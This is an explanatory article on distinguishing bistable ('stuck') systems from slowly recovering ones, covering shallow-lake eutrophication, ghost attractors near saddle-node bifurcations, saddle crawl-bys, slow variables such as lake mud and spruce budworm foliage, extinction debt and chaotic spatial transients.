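# Long transients, ghost attractors and slow recovery mistaken for bistability

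## What is the difference between a system that is stuck and one that is slow?

Some systems change when outside conditions push them and don't change back when the push ends. A stuck, or bistable, system can settle in either of two states under the same conditions. A large enough disturbance moves it from one to the other, where it stays until something pushes it again. A slow system can settle in only one state and is already returning there by itself, but too slowly for the available records to show. Ecologists have done much of the work on telling the two apart, economists have their own version of the problem, and the same question applies to claims that artificial intelligence will irreversibly erode human skills. Walker and Meyers (2004) gave this distinction as a primary reason for compiling their database of ecological thresholds, because it can matter so much for how people manage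 a system.

### A lake that stays murky

Shallow lakes are the standard example. Phosphorus from sewage and manure feeds algae until the water turns green and the plants on the bottom lose their light. A city then improves its sewage treatment and less phosphorus flows in, but the lake stays green. Something close to this happened at Großer Müggelsee in Berlin. *Response of Submerged Macrophyte Communities to External and Internal Restoration Measures* (Hilt, Alirangues Nuñez and colleagues, 2018) lists it among 49 murky lakes that people tried to restore. It was murky from 1970. Wastewater treatment in its catchment improved from 1989, but for some two decades afterwards the water cleared in spring and clouded over again in summer. An observer in August 1999 would have seen a cloudy lake after ten years of cleaner inflow. The water became stably clear in 2011 or 2014 (the paper gives both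 dates).

Such a lake may be stuck. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes how murky water can maintain itself. It lets too little light reach the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and foraging fish stir up the mud, which makes the water murkier. The small animals that graze on algae also have nowhere to hide, so fish eat them and the algae flourish. Clear water maintains itself too, because plants hold the mud down, take up nutrients and shelter the grazers.

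A lake that stays green for decades after its phosphorus inflow falls may be recovering slowly, without having a second stable state. Sondergaard, Jensen and Jeppesen (2001), in *Retention and Internal Loading of Phosphorus in Shallow, Eutrophic Lakes*, trace the delay to phosphorus that settled into the mud during the polluted years and then leaks out. The leak weakens over time, but recovery can take decades where the mud holds a lot of phosphorus. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, puts the delay at 10 to 40 years in some cases, and notes that the mud can supply 90 per cent of the summer's phosphorus in nutrient-rich lakes that mix often and contain little iron.

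### The ball and the plot

The inflow of phosphorus is a driver, an outside condition that affects how the lake changes. The amount of algae in the water describes the lake's state. An equilibrium is a state the lake stays in if nothing disturbs it.

Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, in *Transient phenomena in ecology* (2018), picture a system as a ball rolling on an uneven surface. The bottom of a well is a stable equilibrium because a ball nudged away from it rolls back. The top of a peak is also an equilibrium, since a perfectly balanced ball would stay there, but it is unstable. A stable equilibrium is the simplest kind of attractor, a term that also covers stable repeating patterns such as population cycles. A well's basin of attraction is the set of all places from which the ball ends up in that well. A surface with two wells is bistable, and the peak between them is the unstable threshold.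 A system may therefore return after a small disturbance but end up somewhere else after a large one, as Beisner (2003) writes of ecological communities.

A change in the driver reshapes the surface. One well may grow shallower until its bottom and the neighbouring peak merge and vanish, leaving nothing to hold the ball in place. This merger is a saddle-node bifurcation. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) stress that near it, even a tiny change in conditions can set off a large shift. A stuck system is like a ball sitting in the wrong well, while a slow system is like a ball rolling down an almost flat slope towards the only well.

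A one-line equation for phosphorus in a lake, used in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, shows how close the two cases can lie:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ − bXₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) + aₜ

X is the phosphorus in the lake, a is the pollution flowing in, b is the share of phosphorus the lake loses in each time step, and the fraction is recycling from the mud, with q setting how sharply it rises. With q = 2, b = 0.4 and a = 0, X has equilibria at 0, 0.5 and 2, of which the middle one is unstable. A lake that starts at 0.4 cleans itself completely, but one that starts at 0.6 climbs to 2 and stays there, even with no pollution flowing in. As b increases, the two upper equilibria move towards each other, meet at X = 1 when b reaches 0.5, and then disappear. At b = 0.51 the lake cleans itself from any starting point, but as it passes X = 1 it loses only about 1 per cent of its phosphorus per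 step. Theorists call this slow stretch a ghost attractor. An observer could easily fail to tell a lake with b at 0.49 from one with b at 0.51, though the first can stay dirty permanently.

Ecologists usually draw this as a plot of state against driver. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* (Kuiper, van Altena and colleagues, 2015) includes one made with PCLake, a detailed model of an average shallow lake that its developers calibrated on data from more than 40 real ones. The team ran the model for 20 years at each of a series of phosphorus loads, once from a clear start and once from a murky start, and plotted the amount of algae at the end. Both runs end clear below 1.3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day and murky above 3.7. In between, the outcome depends on the start, so the plot has two lines, a low one for clear water that stops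 at 3.7 and a high one for murky water that stops at 1.3. In the simplest theory, each line stops at a saddle-node bifurcation, and the unstable threshold runs between them.

In this plot, the lake's algae hardly respond to rising pollution until the load reaches 3.7, when the water turns cloudy. Cutting the load back to 3, or even 2, doesn't clear the water, which recovers only once the load drops below 1.3. This dependence on history is hysteresis, and in the strict sense it remains however slowly the load changes and however long anyone waits. Between the two critical loads, a single large disturbance can also move the lake from one state to the other. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* gives the example of people cutting down the plants. Schindler uses "hysteresis" more loosely, for something that delays recovery by 10 to 40 years, and much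 of that delay may be slow recovery rather than hysteresis in the strict sense.

The width of the two-line band depends heavily on the model. When Hilt and colleagues added to PCLake the shade cast by algae growing on the leaves of water plants, the band shrank to between 1.06 and 1.3 milligrams. A murky lake that receives 2 milligrams of phosphorus may be stuck in Kuiper's version, but in Hilt's version it is neither stuck nor slow, because it still receives too much phosphorus to become clear. So it is worth checking that the cause has gone away before choosing between the two explanations.

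Ecologists dispute whether real lakes follow this plot at all. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared algae with nutrients in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes came in two kinds at the same nutrient level, averaging each lake over several years should make two clusters stand out. They found one cluster, which grew tighter with averaging. In the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus explained about 70 per cent of the variation in algae in single years and 83 per cent in five-year averages. They conclude that the theory of alternative stable states (the ecologists' name for bistability) does not hold up.

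This is strong evidence against lakes having two different levels of algae at the same concentration of phosphorus in the water. It bears less directly on Kuiper's plot, where the horizontal axis shows the phosphorus flowing in. If feedbacks in the mud and the food web kept the concentration high, a stuck lake would still fall on Davidson's single line. Even so, the textbook example of bistability is clearly less well established than textbooks suggest.

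### What counts as a long transient

Hastings and colleagues define a long transient by two properties. First, a regime such as a nearly constant population or a regular cycle persists for a long time but is only quasi-stable, meaning that it eventually gives way to something else. The system approaches this regime fairly quickly, as it would approach an attractor. Second, the switch out of the regime takes much less time than the regime lasted. This switch can happen without any change outside the system. They measure time in units that suit the system, usually generations, so their examples range from plankton communities that changed over three to eight weeks to extinctions that took up to a century.

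A lake that gets slightly clearer every year does not strictly meet this definition. It has no plateau and no sudden switch, and in the simplest kind of recovery the change is fastest at the start. But ecologists often use the term more loosely. The same paper's table of examples includes extinction debt, the delayed loss of species after their habitat shrinks, which can proceed quite steadily. Francis, Abbott and colleagues, in *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems*, require only that the behaviour is not the system's final one and that it lasts for roughly dozens of generations or longer. The looser sense is more useful in practice, because whether a system is on a plateau or changing slowly, the observer's record is too short to show where it is heading.

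### A recovery that takes sixty years

Suppose a system closes its gap to equilibrium at a rate proportional to the gap that remains. After t years, the fraction of the gap remaining is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the relaxation time, the time the system needs to close about 63 per cent of the gap. If τ is 60 years, the system closes only about 15 per cent of the gap in the first 10 years and 28 per cent in the first 20. It needs 42 years to close half the gap and 138 years to close 90 per cent.

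These figures are calculated for an imaginary lake. Davidson and colleagues provide a realistic level of noise. They report that nutrient concentrations in their lakes had a coefficient of variation of about 0.35, so a typical year is roughly 35 per cent above or below the average. If the noise in our imaginary record is 35 per cent of the original gap, it hides a 15 per cent improvement spread over a decade. Averaging five independent years still leaves a scatter of about 16 per cent. A straight line fitted to eleven annual readings would put the ten-year change at 15 per cent, with a standard error of about 33 percentage points. It would take about thirty years of readings for the change to reach twice its standard error.

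Even noise half as large would hide a slow system's change during the first decade. A stuck system and a slow one would both produce a record that looks flat for ten years, so a flat record gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

### Two ways to be wrong

A slow system can be mistaken for a stuck one. Francis and colleagues note that managers may act on a lake, monitor it for decades, see no change and conclude that they failed. Schindler suspects that something similar has happened often, and that where phosphorus cuts appeared not to work, monitoring may have stopped too early to detect the recovery. Francis and colleagues cite a review of eight European and American lakes in which the cuts worked every time, but the lakes took 5 to 30 years to respond. Managers who monitored the slowest of these lakes for only ten years could well have concluded that the cuts had failed.

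Mistaking a slow lake for a stuck one can lead people to abandon a policy that is working or to add an expensive intervention that the lake might not have needed. Francis and colleagues make the same point about a Minnesota grassland where non-native grasses stayed dominant for decades after experimenters stopped adding nitrogen. Doing little or nothing is an option there only if the grassland is slow, because if it is bistable, the native plants will not return without help.

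The opposite error is to mistake a temporary state for a permanent one. Scheffer wrote in 2001 that temporarily reducing the fish stock can often switch a murky lake to a stable clear state. Later records give this claim less support. In 1987, managers drained Zwemlust, a small Dutch lake, removed all the fish and restocked it with pike and rudd. The lake was clear for nine years and then turned murky again. In Hilt and colleagues' survey, only four of the 28 lakes that received in-lake treatment, such as fish removal or dredging, reached lasting clear water, although the later history of several others is unknown. A survey of these lakes three years after treatment would have found many more successes.

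The distinction matters for managing Lake Christina in Minnesota, where the water stayed clear for as long as ten years after fish removals but eventually turned murky again every time. Francis and colleagues report that the murky state now appears to be the only stable one, because nutrient inflow and water levels have changed. Clear water lasts only while managers keep intervening, so a manager who mistook the clear years for a second stable state could reasonably decide to stop.

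## How can an equilibrium that no longer exists hold a system in place?

With b at 0.51, a lake that follows the phosphorus equation slows down near a ghost attractor. The simplest equation that behaves this way is

dx/dt = μ + x²

where x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, and μ is the driver, measured so that the saddle-node bifurcation falls at zero. Almost any saddle-node bifurcation looks like this from close up, so what holds for this equation holds approximately for many real systems near such a point.

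### The time it takes to pass

The speed is zero at an equilibrium. When μ is −0.01, the equilibria are x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. A system that starts between them drifts down to −0.1, and one that starts below −0.1 climbs up to it, so −0.1 is stable. A system that starts above 0.1 rises without limit, so 0.1 is an unstable threshold. As μ rises, the two equilibria approach each other, and at μ = 0 they merge at x = 0. Once μ is positive, the speed is positive everywhere, so x never stops rising.

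At x = 0, however, the speed is only μ. If μ is 0.01, a system at x = −1 moves at a speed of 1.01, but by the time it reaches zero it has slowed to 0.01. It creeps past the place where the equilibria met and then speeds up again. To find out how long this takes, divide each short stretch dx by the speed there and add up the results:

time = ∫ dx / (μ + x²) = π/√μ

This is the time a system takes to go from far below zero to far above it. It is about 31 time units when μ is 0.01 and about 314 when μ is 0.0001. The exact start and finish hardly matter, because the system spends nearly all its time close to zero. When μ is 0.01, going from −1 to 1 takes 29 of the 31 units.

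Making μ a hundred times smaller makes the delay only ten times longer, because the lowest speed falls a hundredfold but the slow stretch also becomes a tenth as long. The stretch runs roughly from −√μ to √μ, since beyond those points x² is larger than μ and the system speeds up. Its length therefore shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02.

Kuehn notes in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008) that this inverse square-root law holds for any generic saddle-node bifurcation in a sufficiently smooth system, however many variables it has. The law changes only in degenerate cases, such as when x⁴ replaces x².

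When μ is positive, the equilibria are gone, but the equation μ + x² = 0 still has two imaginary solutions, each at a distance √μ from the real line. *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021) traces the delay in a population model to such solutions. Just after the bifurcation, they lie so close to the real line that they form a narrow channel, which slows the population on its way to extinction.

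The lake equation shows roughly the same pattern. A lake that starts at X = 2 with no pollution flowing in takes 10 steps to fall to X = 0.5 if b is 0.6. It takes about 50 steps if b is 0.51 and about 190 if b is 0.501.

### A native species that seems to survive

In the lake, the ghost is what remains of a bad state, and it delays recovery. The ghost of a good state delays collapse instead. Hastings and colleagues illustrate this with a native species, v, that competes with an invader, u:

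du/dt = u(1 − u) − 0.9uⁿv

dv/dt = 10[v(1 − v) − 1.1uⁿv]

Each species grows to a density of 1 when alone. The uⁿv terms represent the harm the two species do to each other, and a lower n means more harm as long as the invader is below its full density.

With n = 3, the two species can coexist. A native population above a density of about 0.07 settles at 0.58, and a smaller one dies out. With n = 1.8, the native always dies out, but it first lingers at a density of around 0.3.

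Early in an invasion the native is abundant and the invader rare, so the system starts on the side where it must pass the ghost. A biologist who monitored it for a moderate time would see both species at steady densities and could easily conclude that they will coexist indefinitely. The length of this delay depends heavily on n. A rough calculation from the equations puts the bifurcation at n ≈ 1.81 and the delay at about 100 time units for n = 1.8, but only about 20 for n = 1.55.

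*Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case in a model of ocean plankton and the oxygen they produce. If the rate of oxygen production, A, falls below a critical value, the only attractor left is one with no plankton and no oxygen. The team set A at 1.38, just below that value. Oxygen fell quickly at first, changed by less than 10 per cent either way between about time 30 and time 300, and then collapsed. Someone observing only from time 50 to time 250 would have thought the ocean was healthy.

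A ghost can fluctuate chaotically instead of resembling a steady state. Hastings and colleagues also describe a food chain in which a resource, a consumer and a predator fluctuate chaotically forever when the resource's carrying capacity is 0.99. At a carrying capacity of 1, the chaotic attractor is gone and the predator is certain to die out, but the same irregular fluctuations can continue for a long time before it does.

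### Telling a ghost from other slow places

A system can linger because it is near a ghost, because it is moving slowly past a saddle, or because one of its variables changes slowly, and all three can produce much the same plateau in a record. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, point out that theorists have had no generally accepted definition of a ghost, and they propose one.

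Their definition requires a point where the system moves more slowly than anywhere nearby but does not stop, and that no path stays near for ever. Most long transients meet both conditions, so the definition depends mainly on a third requirement, that the slow point has a parent saddle-node. This means that when the driver is moved back to its critical value, the slow point must become the equilibrium at which the stable and unstable equilibria merge.

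PyGhostID, the Python package that Koch and Nandan built on this definition, looks for a trace that the parent leaves behind, because finding the parent itself would mean searching through all possible settings of the model. If two systems follow dx/dt = μ + x² and start close together below zero, the one behind moves faster, so the gap between them narrows. Once both have passed zero, the one in front moves faster and the gap widens. The trace is therefore an eigenvalue of the system (the local rate at which small gaps grow or shrink) that changes from negative to positive along the path.

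The program takes a simulated path through a model, picks out the slowest points and checks that the path leaves each one. It then checks for this change of sign in the eigenvalues. Close to a saddle the eigenvalues keep their signs, so the program does not count a slow passage there as a ghost.

Koch and Nandan tested the program on models whose slowness they could already explain. One was a model of corals and seaweed that other researchers had proposed to explain why reefs recover poorly from repeated disturbances. The simulated reef slowed down twice, once near a saddle and once near a ghost, and the program flagged only the ghost. It also correctly flagged nothing in a predator-prey model that slows down near two saddles, or in a model of a nerve cell in which one variable changes a hundred times more slowly than the other.

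The same program found a sequence of ghosts in a model of two climate systems that push each other over their thresholds. With warming set just above both thresholds, a simulated path lingered at one ghost and then at another before it reached a stable state. When a system like that leaves one plateau, the next may also be temporary.

Koch and Nandan conjecture that every ghost produces the sign change, but they could not prove it, and they accept that other mechanisms might produce it too. Because the program works on equations, it can show that a model of a lake contains a ghost, but whether the lake itself does depends on how well the model represents it.

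### Ghosts in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike lake managers, can remove a driver within minutes and repeat the trial many times. Nandan, Das and colleagues (2022) did this with human breast cells in *Cells use molecular working memory to navigate in changing chemoattractant fields*. These cells move towards a protein called epidermal growth factor. When they detect more of it on one side, the receptors on that side become active. The team used a mathematical model to predict that a cell with the right number of receptors is just short of the point at which this lopsided state becomes permanent. If the signal disappears, the lopsided state should linger as a ghost.

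The team exposed cells to a gradient of the protein for an hour, washed it out within about five minutes and recorded the receptors for another three hours. In 20 cells, the lopsided activity lasted about 40 minutes on average after the wash-out (range 4 to 159 minutes). The cells kept their elongated shape for about as long. In a separate experiment with a five-hour gradient, 23 cells kept moving towards where the source had been for about 50 minutes.

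Such a delay could also occur if the chemical reactions that switch the receptors off were slow. To check this, the team washed out the protein in the presence of lapatinib, a drug that blocks the receptors' ability to activate one another. Activity then fell exponentially, with a half-life of about 10 minutes. Without the drug, the half-life was 30 minutes, and activity persisted for a while before dropping quickly, as expected near a ghost.

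This is good evidence that the delay depends on feedback among the receptors and isn't just slow decay. The claim that this feedback produces a ghost depends more on the model. The researchers suggest that durations vary widely because cells have different numbers of receptors, which would put some cells nearer the bifurcation than others. Under the square-root law alone, a fortyfold range of durations would require a 1,600-fold range of distances from the bifurcation, so something else probably contributes. Random noise is an obvious candidate, although Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, found in simulations that the average time spent near a ghost barely changes over a wide range of noise levels.

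Small electrical devices provide a more direct test of the law, because an engineer can choose the driver exactly. In the simplest of them, a voltage pulls a movable plate towards a fixed one. Below a critical voltage the movable plate settles at an equilibrium, and above it the plate snaps shut. Many experimenters had noticed that just above the critical voltage the plate pauses partway before it closes. Gomez (2017), in *Delayed pull-in transitions in overdamped MEMS devices*, derived an inverse square-root law for the closing time that described the slowing well across a wide range of measurements that other groups had published.

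The comparison uses existing data and covers only devices in which friction matters much more than inertia, but it tests how the delay changes with distance from the bifurcation, which the cell experiments leave open. Gomez also proposes estimating the critical voltage from the closing times. If the delay follows the square-root law, one divided by the square of the delay should fall in a straight line to zero as the voltage approaches the critical value. Nobody has the set of nearly identical lakes, at known distances from their thresholds, needed to do the same for lakes.

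### Crossing a threshold and coming back

If a system is slow to leave the place where an equilibrium used to be, a driver can cross the bifurcation for a while and return before the system has gone far. The two equilibria then reappear, and the system goes back to its old state unless it has already passed the restored unstable threshold, in which case it continues to the new one.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how large and how long such an overshoot can be. The system avoids tipping if

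d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is the greatest distance by which the driver exceeds the threshold and t is the time it spends above it. The constant d depends on the system. To find it, take the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances while the driver is still just below the threshold, square it, and divide by the remaining distance to the threshold. An overshoot four times as large can last only half as long.

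For dx/dt = μ + x², d is 4, so the limit on the duration is 2/√R. A driver that peaks at μ = 0.01 can stay above zero for about 20 time units, and one that peaks at 0.0001 for about 200. Both durations are a little under two thirds of the time the system would need to pass the ghost if the driver stayed at its peak.

Ritchie and his co-authors applied the law to a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land warms faster than the sea, and the difference draws in moist wind. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which warms the land further and strengthens the wind. If the region reflects too much sunlight, for example because of air pollution, this feedback fails and the monsoon shuts down. In the model about 47 per cent of sunlight is reflected today, and the threshold is at about 53 per cent. The team let the reflected share rise past the threshold and return to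 today's value in four scenarios:

| Greatest excess over the threshold (R) | Time above the threshold (t) | R × t² | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.64 | monsoon recovers |
| 0.02 | 11 | 2.4 | monsoon recovers |
| 0.027 | 12.7 | 4.4 | on the boundary |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 5.3 | monsoon shuts down |

The last two scenarios are almost the same, which shows how sharp the limit is without noise. With random disturbances, Ritchie and colleagues can give only a probability of tipping, and the system may tip even if the driver never reaches the threshold.

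The law assumes that the driver changes slowly compared with the system and rises only a little past the threshold, along a smooth arc. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) confirms the law for shallow overshoots but finds that the permitted time shrinks faster than the law predicts for larger ones. At the extreme, an overshoot four times as large can last only a quarter as long. Applying the law to a large overshoot would therefore overestimate the time available.

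Researchers can estimate d from data without a full model, because successive readings are more alike when a system recovers slowly from small disturbances. But the calculation also requires the position of the threshold, which is the hardest thing to know for most real systems. If the driver rose to some level for a few years and the system didn't collapse, that doesn't help much in locating the threshold, which may lie above that level, or below it if the driver came back in time.

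### How close the driver has to be

Ghosts cause long delays only when the driver is close to the bifurcation, and in the published examples it is very close. Calculated from the settings that Morozov and colleagues give, the critical value of A in the plankton model is about 1.384, so their value of 1.38 is only 0.3 per cent past it. By the square-root law, the plateau of 270 time units would shrink to about 60 if A were 5 per cent past the critical value. In Hastings and colleagues' competition model, n = 1.8 is less than 1 per cent past the critical value. Koch and Nandan found ghosts over a wide range of settings in a model of two linked nerve cells, but pronounced delays only near the bifurcation.

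A rough calculation shows how unusual very long delays are. Suppose the driver μ in dx/dt = μ + x² is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. At μ = 1, the passage takes about 3 time units. The chance of a delay at least ten times as long is 1 per cent, and the chance of one at least a hundred times as long is 1 in 10,000. A ghost can produce a delay of any length, but a very long one requires a coincidence or some reason for the driver to sit so near the threshold.

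Sometimes there is a reason for a system to be close to the bifurcation. Nandan and colleagues suggest that evolution may have tuned cells to its edge, where they can remember a signal briefly and still respond to a new one. A slowly drifting driver also has to pass near the threshold, although it may not stay there long. A government that cuts a lake's pollution step by step may stop just after the murky equilibrium has vanished, when the cuts are barely large enough to remove it.

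In that last case, the theory predicts that a modest further cut in the load should shorten the recovery sharply. In the lake equation, raising b from 0.501 to 0.51 reduces the delay from about 190 steps to about 50. If the load is already far below the critical value and the lake is still green after twenty years, a ghost is an unlikely explanation, unless a single time unit in that lake lasts for years, in which case the lake is slow for some other reason and the ghost adds little to the explanation.

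## What else can make recovery take so long?

When a ghost is unlikely, several other mechanisms could explain the slow recovery without a vanished equilibrium. Hastings and colleagues group the causes of long transients into ghosts, crawl-bys, slow variables, high dimension (many species, places or time lags) and noise, and *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) gives much the same list. The table divides these groups further by what sets the length of the delay. Noise has no row because it can shorten or prolong any of these delays.

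| Mechanism | Why the system lingers | How long the delay lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | The driver is just past a bifurcation | Grows as one over the square root of the distance past it |
| Crawl-by | The system passes close to a saddle | Grows as the logarithm of one over the starting distance |
| Slow store | A fast part follows a part that changes slowly | In proportion to the slow part's response time |
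| Delayed extinction | A population shrinks a little each generation | Generation time × logarithm of starting numbers ÷ rate of loss |
| Spread through space | A species has to return from far away | Distance ÷ speed |
| Chaotic transient | Many linked places fluctuate irregularly before they settle | Can grow exponentially with the number of places |
| Arrival order | Early arrivals keep their places until they die | Longer where deaths are rare and the habitat is uniform |

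### Passing close to a saddle

A saddle is an equilibrium that attracts in some directions and repels in others. A ball rolling down a ridge into a mountain pass slows down in the pass and then drops into the valley on one side. If it started exactly on the crest it would stop in the pass, but any small distance d to one side grows. Near the saddle it grows at a rate proportional to itself, so after a time t it is d × e^(λt), where λ is the escape rate. The system gets away when this distance reaches about 1, measured in units of the size of the slow region. Solving for t gives

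t ≈ (1/λ) ln(1/d)

Chatterjee and Acharyya (2022), in *Critical Slowing Down along the Separatrix of Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition*, simulated rabbits, x, and sheep, y, that compete for food:

dx/dt = x(3 − x − 2y)

dy/dt = y(2 − x − y)

In a model of competing rabbits and sheep, either the rabbits survive and settle at 3, or the sheep survive and settle at 2. A saddle at x = 1, y = 1 lies on the line dividing the two basins of attraction. When the simulation started near this line, both populations stayed close to 1 for a while, as if they could coexist, and then one died out. The time to settle rose with the logarithm of 1/d, where d is the starting distance from the line. The rise was not clear for starts near the part of the line below the saddle, although the formula should hold there too for starts close enough to the line.

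The escape rate in this model is about 0.41, so the formula gives a delay of about 11 time units for d = 0.01 and about 22 for d = 0.0001. Starting a hundred times closer only doubles the delay, whereas reducing μ a hundredfold makes a ghost's delay ten times longer.

Very long crawl-bys should therefore be rarer than very long ghosts. If d is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of a delay longer than 10/λ is about 1 in 22,000. A long crawl-by needs either a very small escape rate or some reason for the system to start extremely close to the incoming path.

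Population decline can slow recovery because it easily leaves very few survivors. Suppose pollution halves a lake's plants every year for 20 years, leaving about a millionth of them. If the water then improves and the plants grow by 10 per cent a year, they need about 145 years to return to their old density, and for the first 97 years they cover less than 1 per cent of their former area. The plantless lake is a saddle because the rest of the lake settles into the state it would have without plants, while the few survivors slowly multiply. *Characterizing long transients in consumer-resource systems with group defense and nonreproductive stages* (2022) describes the same pattern in a model where abundant consumers eat a resource down to almost nothing. The resource looks extinct for a long time and then recovers.

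In such a case, planting enough to raise the population from a millionth to a thousandth of its old density would halve the wait. Without planting, the few survivors can die out by chance, and then the plants won't return unless someone or something brings them back.

A bistable system can also change slowly before it reaches a stable state, so a temporary plateau doesn't rule out bistability. The rabbits and sheep are bistable, and their plateau comes before they reach either stable state. *Analysis of long transients and detection of early warning signals of extinction* (2022) reports a similar delay in a bistable predator-prey model, where the time to reach an attractor grows without limit as the starting point approaches the basin boundary.

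Flour beetles provide some laboratory evidence. Hastings and colleagues cite a population that stayed almost constant for about 70 weeks, or 15 generations, before it began to swing widely. A model that describes the beetles quite accurately has a saddle near this plateau. Morozov and colleagues add that only some of the experiments showed the plateau, although the starting numbers were similar, as one would expect if small random differences determine how close each population comes to the saddle.

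Saddles may be common in complicated systems. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, argue that an equilibrium is stable only if it attracts in every direction, and that this becomes unlikely as the number of variables grows. If each direction attracts with a probability of 0.9, only about 0.5 per cent of equilibria in a system with 50 variables are stable, and nearly all the rest are saddles. This calculation treats the directions as independent, which is a crude assumption for a real ecosystem. Also, a saddle delays a system only if the system comes near it.

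### A fast part that follows a slow one

Many systems contain a store that fills and empties slowly, such as soil, lake mud or the foliage of a forest. The faster parts of the system adjust to this store almost at once and then change only as it changes. If algae respond to phosphorus within a season but the mud has a relaxation time of 60 years, the algae will also recover with a relaxation time of about 60 years. Removing the phosphorus-rich mud could shorten the recovery, while removing the algae would only clear the water briefly.

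The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats the needles of fir trees, is the classic example. A standard equation for its numbers is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/10) − x²/(1 + x²)

where x is the density of budworms on the foliage. The last term is the number that birds eat, which levels off when the birds have had their fill. The growth rate r is larger when there is more foliage.

If the foliage never changes, the budworms are bistable when r is between about 0.38 and 0.56. At r = 0.5, for example, they have stable densities of about 0.7 and 7.3, with an unstable threshold at 2. The high density disappears when r falls below the bistable range, and the low one disappears when r rises above it.

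But the foliage grows while budworms are scarce, and r rises slowly until the birds can no longer keep the budworms down. An outbreak follows and strips the trees, r falls below 0.38, and the budworms crash. If the foliage grows by 1 per cent a year, r takes about 38 years to get from 0.38 to 0.56, and if it grows by 2 per cent a year, about 19. Even much faster budworm reproduction would barely change these times. Hastings and colleagues give the length of the cycle as about 50 years, which is 50 or more budworm generations but only about five renewals of the foliage.

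This counts as hysteresis between two stable states if one treats foliage as an outside driver, but if foliage is part of the system, the quiet years and the outbreak are both temporary phases of one repeating cycle. Hastings and colleagues note that people often regard slow variables as outside influences when they could equally well count them as part of the system. Including foliage in the system is safer for predicting what happens if one waits, because the foliage will change in the meantime.

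The early part of a record from a slow-fast system can also be misleading. Morozov and colleagues simulated two competing species, one of which grows 500 times faster than the other. The fast species eventually wins, but at first it almost vanishes, and someone who stopped watching after 20 time units would expect it to die out.

A slow store requires much less of a coincidence than a ghost or a crawl-by, because the driver needn't be near a bifurcation and the system needn't start near any special path. It is therefore the first explanation to check when a lake is still green 20 years after a large cut in phosphorus, and taking cores from the mud is a direct way to check it.

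### Populations that take generations to respond

Long-lived organisms can outlast the conditions that allowed them to establish. An old forest may contain trees that can no longer replace themselves, and it will look healthy until they die. These future losses are part of its extinction debt.

If a population loses a fixed share of its members each generation, its time to extinction increases with the logarithm of its initial size. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10 per cent per generation falls to a single individual after about 87 generations. Starting with a million adds only another 44 generations. If the population of 10,000 shrinks by 1 per cent per generation instead, the decline takes more than 900 generations. Eighty-seven generations take 87 years for an annual plant and more than 4,000 years for a tree with a generation time of 50 years.

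Observed delays are shorter than the longest of these. Hastings and colleagues give a range of 20 to 100 generations or more, and 1 to 100 years, for plants, birds, fish, lichens and other groups after habitat loss. The upper end partly reflects how long people have kept records. Chance also matters once populations are small. Morozov and colleagues note that changing the level of noise in a model can change the time to extinction by several orders of magnitude.

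A population with an extinction debt is still present, so restoring its habitat in time can prevent its loss. But the same delayed response to habitat change also slows the recovery of its numbers once the habitat is restored. For example, trees that need 40 years to produce seed can't refill a forest in ten.

### Distance and many linked places

A species that has disappeared from a region has to recolonise it from elsewhere. If it spreads at a steady speed c over a distance L, it arrives after a time L/c. At half a kilometre a year, a plant would need 200 years to cross 100 kilometres. A monitoring station at the far end would record no recovery for nearly two centuries and then a rapid one, even though the plant had been spreading at a constant speed throughout. Several stations along the route would detect this steady spread within a few years.

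Space can also cause delays that a map of the species would not explain. Hastings and Higgins (1994), in *Persistence of Transients in Spatially Structured Ecological Models*, simulated a species that reproduces and then disperses along a coast, as Dungeness crabs do when currents carry their larvae. At each place, N adults produce N × e^(r(1−N)) larvae, so crowding reduces reproduction. The larvae settle at various distances from where they were born. When r is large, the population fluctuates chaotically, rising and crashing irregularly even though nothing in the model is random.

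The population often took thousands of generations to reach its final behaviour, and it could change suddenly along the way. A news report on the website of U.S. GLOBEC, an ocean research programme, describes simulated populations that alternated between regular cycles and chaos over as many as 20,000 generations. The environment in the model never changed. A biologist who saw one of these switches in a real crab population would probably look for a cause such as fishing or warmer water.

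In *How often are chaotic transients in spatially extended ecological systems?*, Dhamala, Lai and Holt (2001) checked how typical this is by running the same model at 800 values of the growth rate and 800 of the dispersal distance. The chaos eventually died away in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and appeared to last for ever in the rest. Their test counts a transient only when chaos gives way to regular behaviour, so it would miss a population that switched from one kind of chaos to another. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that chaotic transients are common just because the model can produce them.

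When chaotic transients do occur, they can last extraordinarily long in large systems. For a row of linked patches, Morozov and colleagues distinguish two cases, in which the average duration grows either as a power of the number of patches or exponentially, depending on the strength of dispersal. Suppose a row of 10 patches takes 100 generations to settle. For 20 patches, growth with the square of the number would give 400 generations, while simple exponential growth could give 10,000. The exponential kind is also harder to recognise because its average behaviour stays the same until the chaos ends abruptly. The other kind changes gradually, so an observer might detect a trend.

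Chaotic transients are a better explanation for sudden changes that nobody caused than for a lake or forest slowly returning towards its old state. They matter here mainly because they show how long an ecosystem could behave consistently without having reached an attractor.

### Which species arrived first

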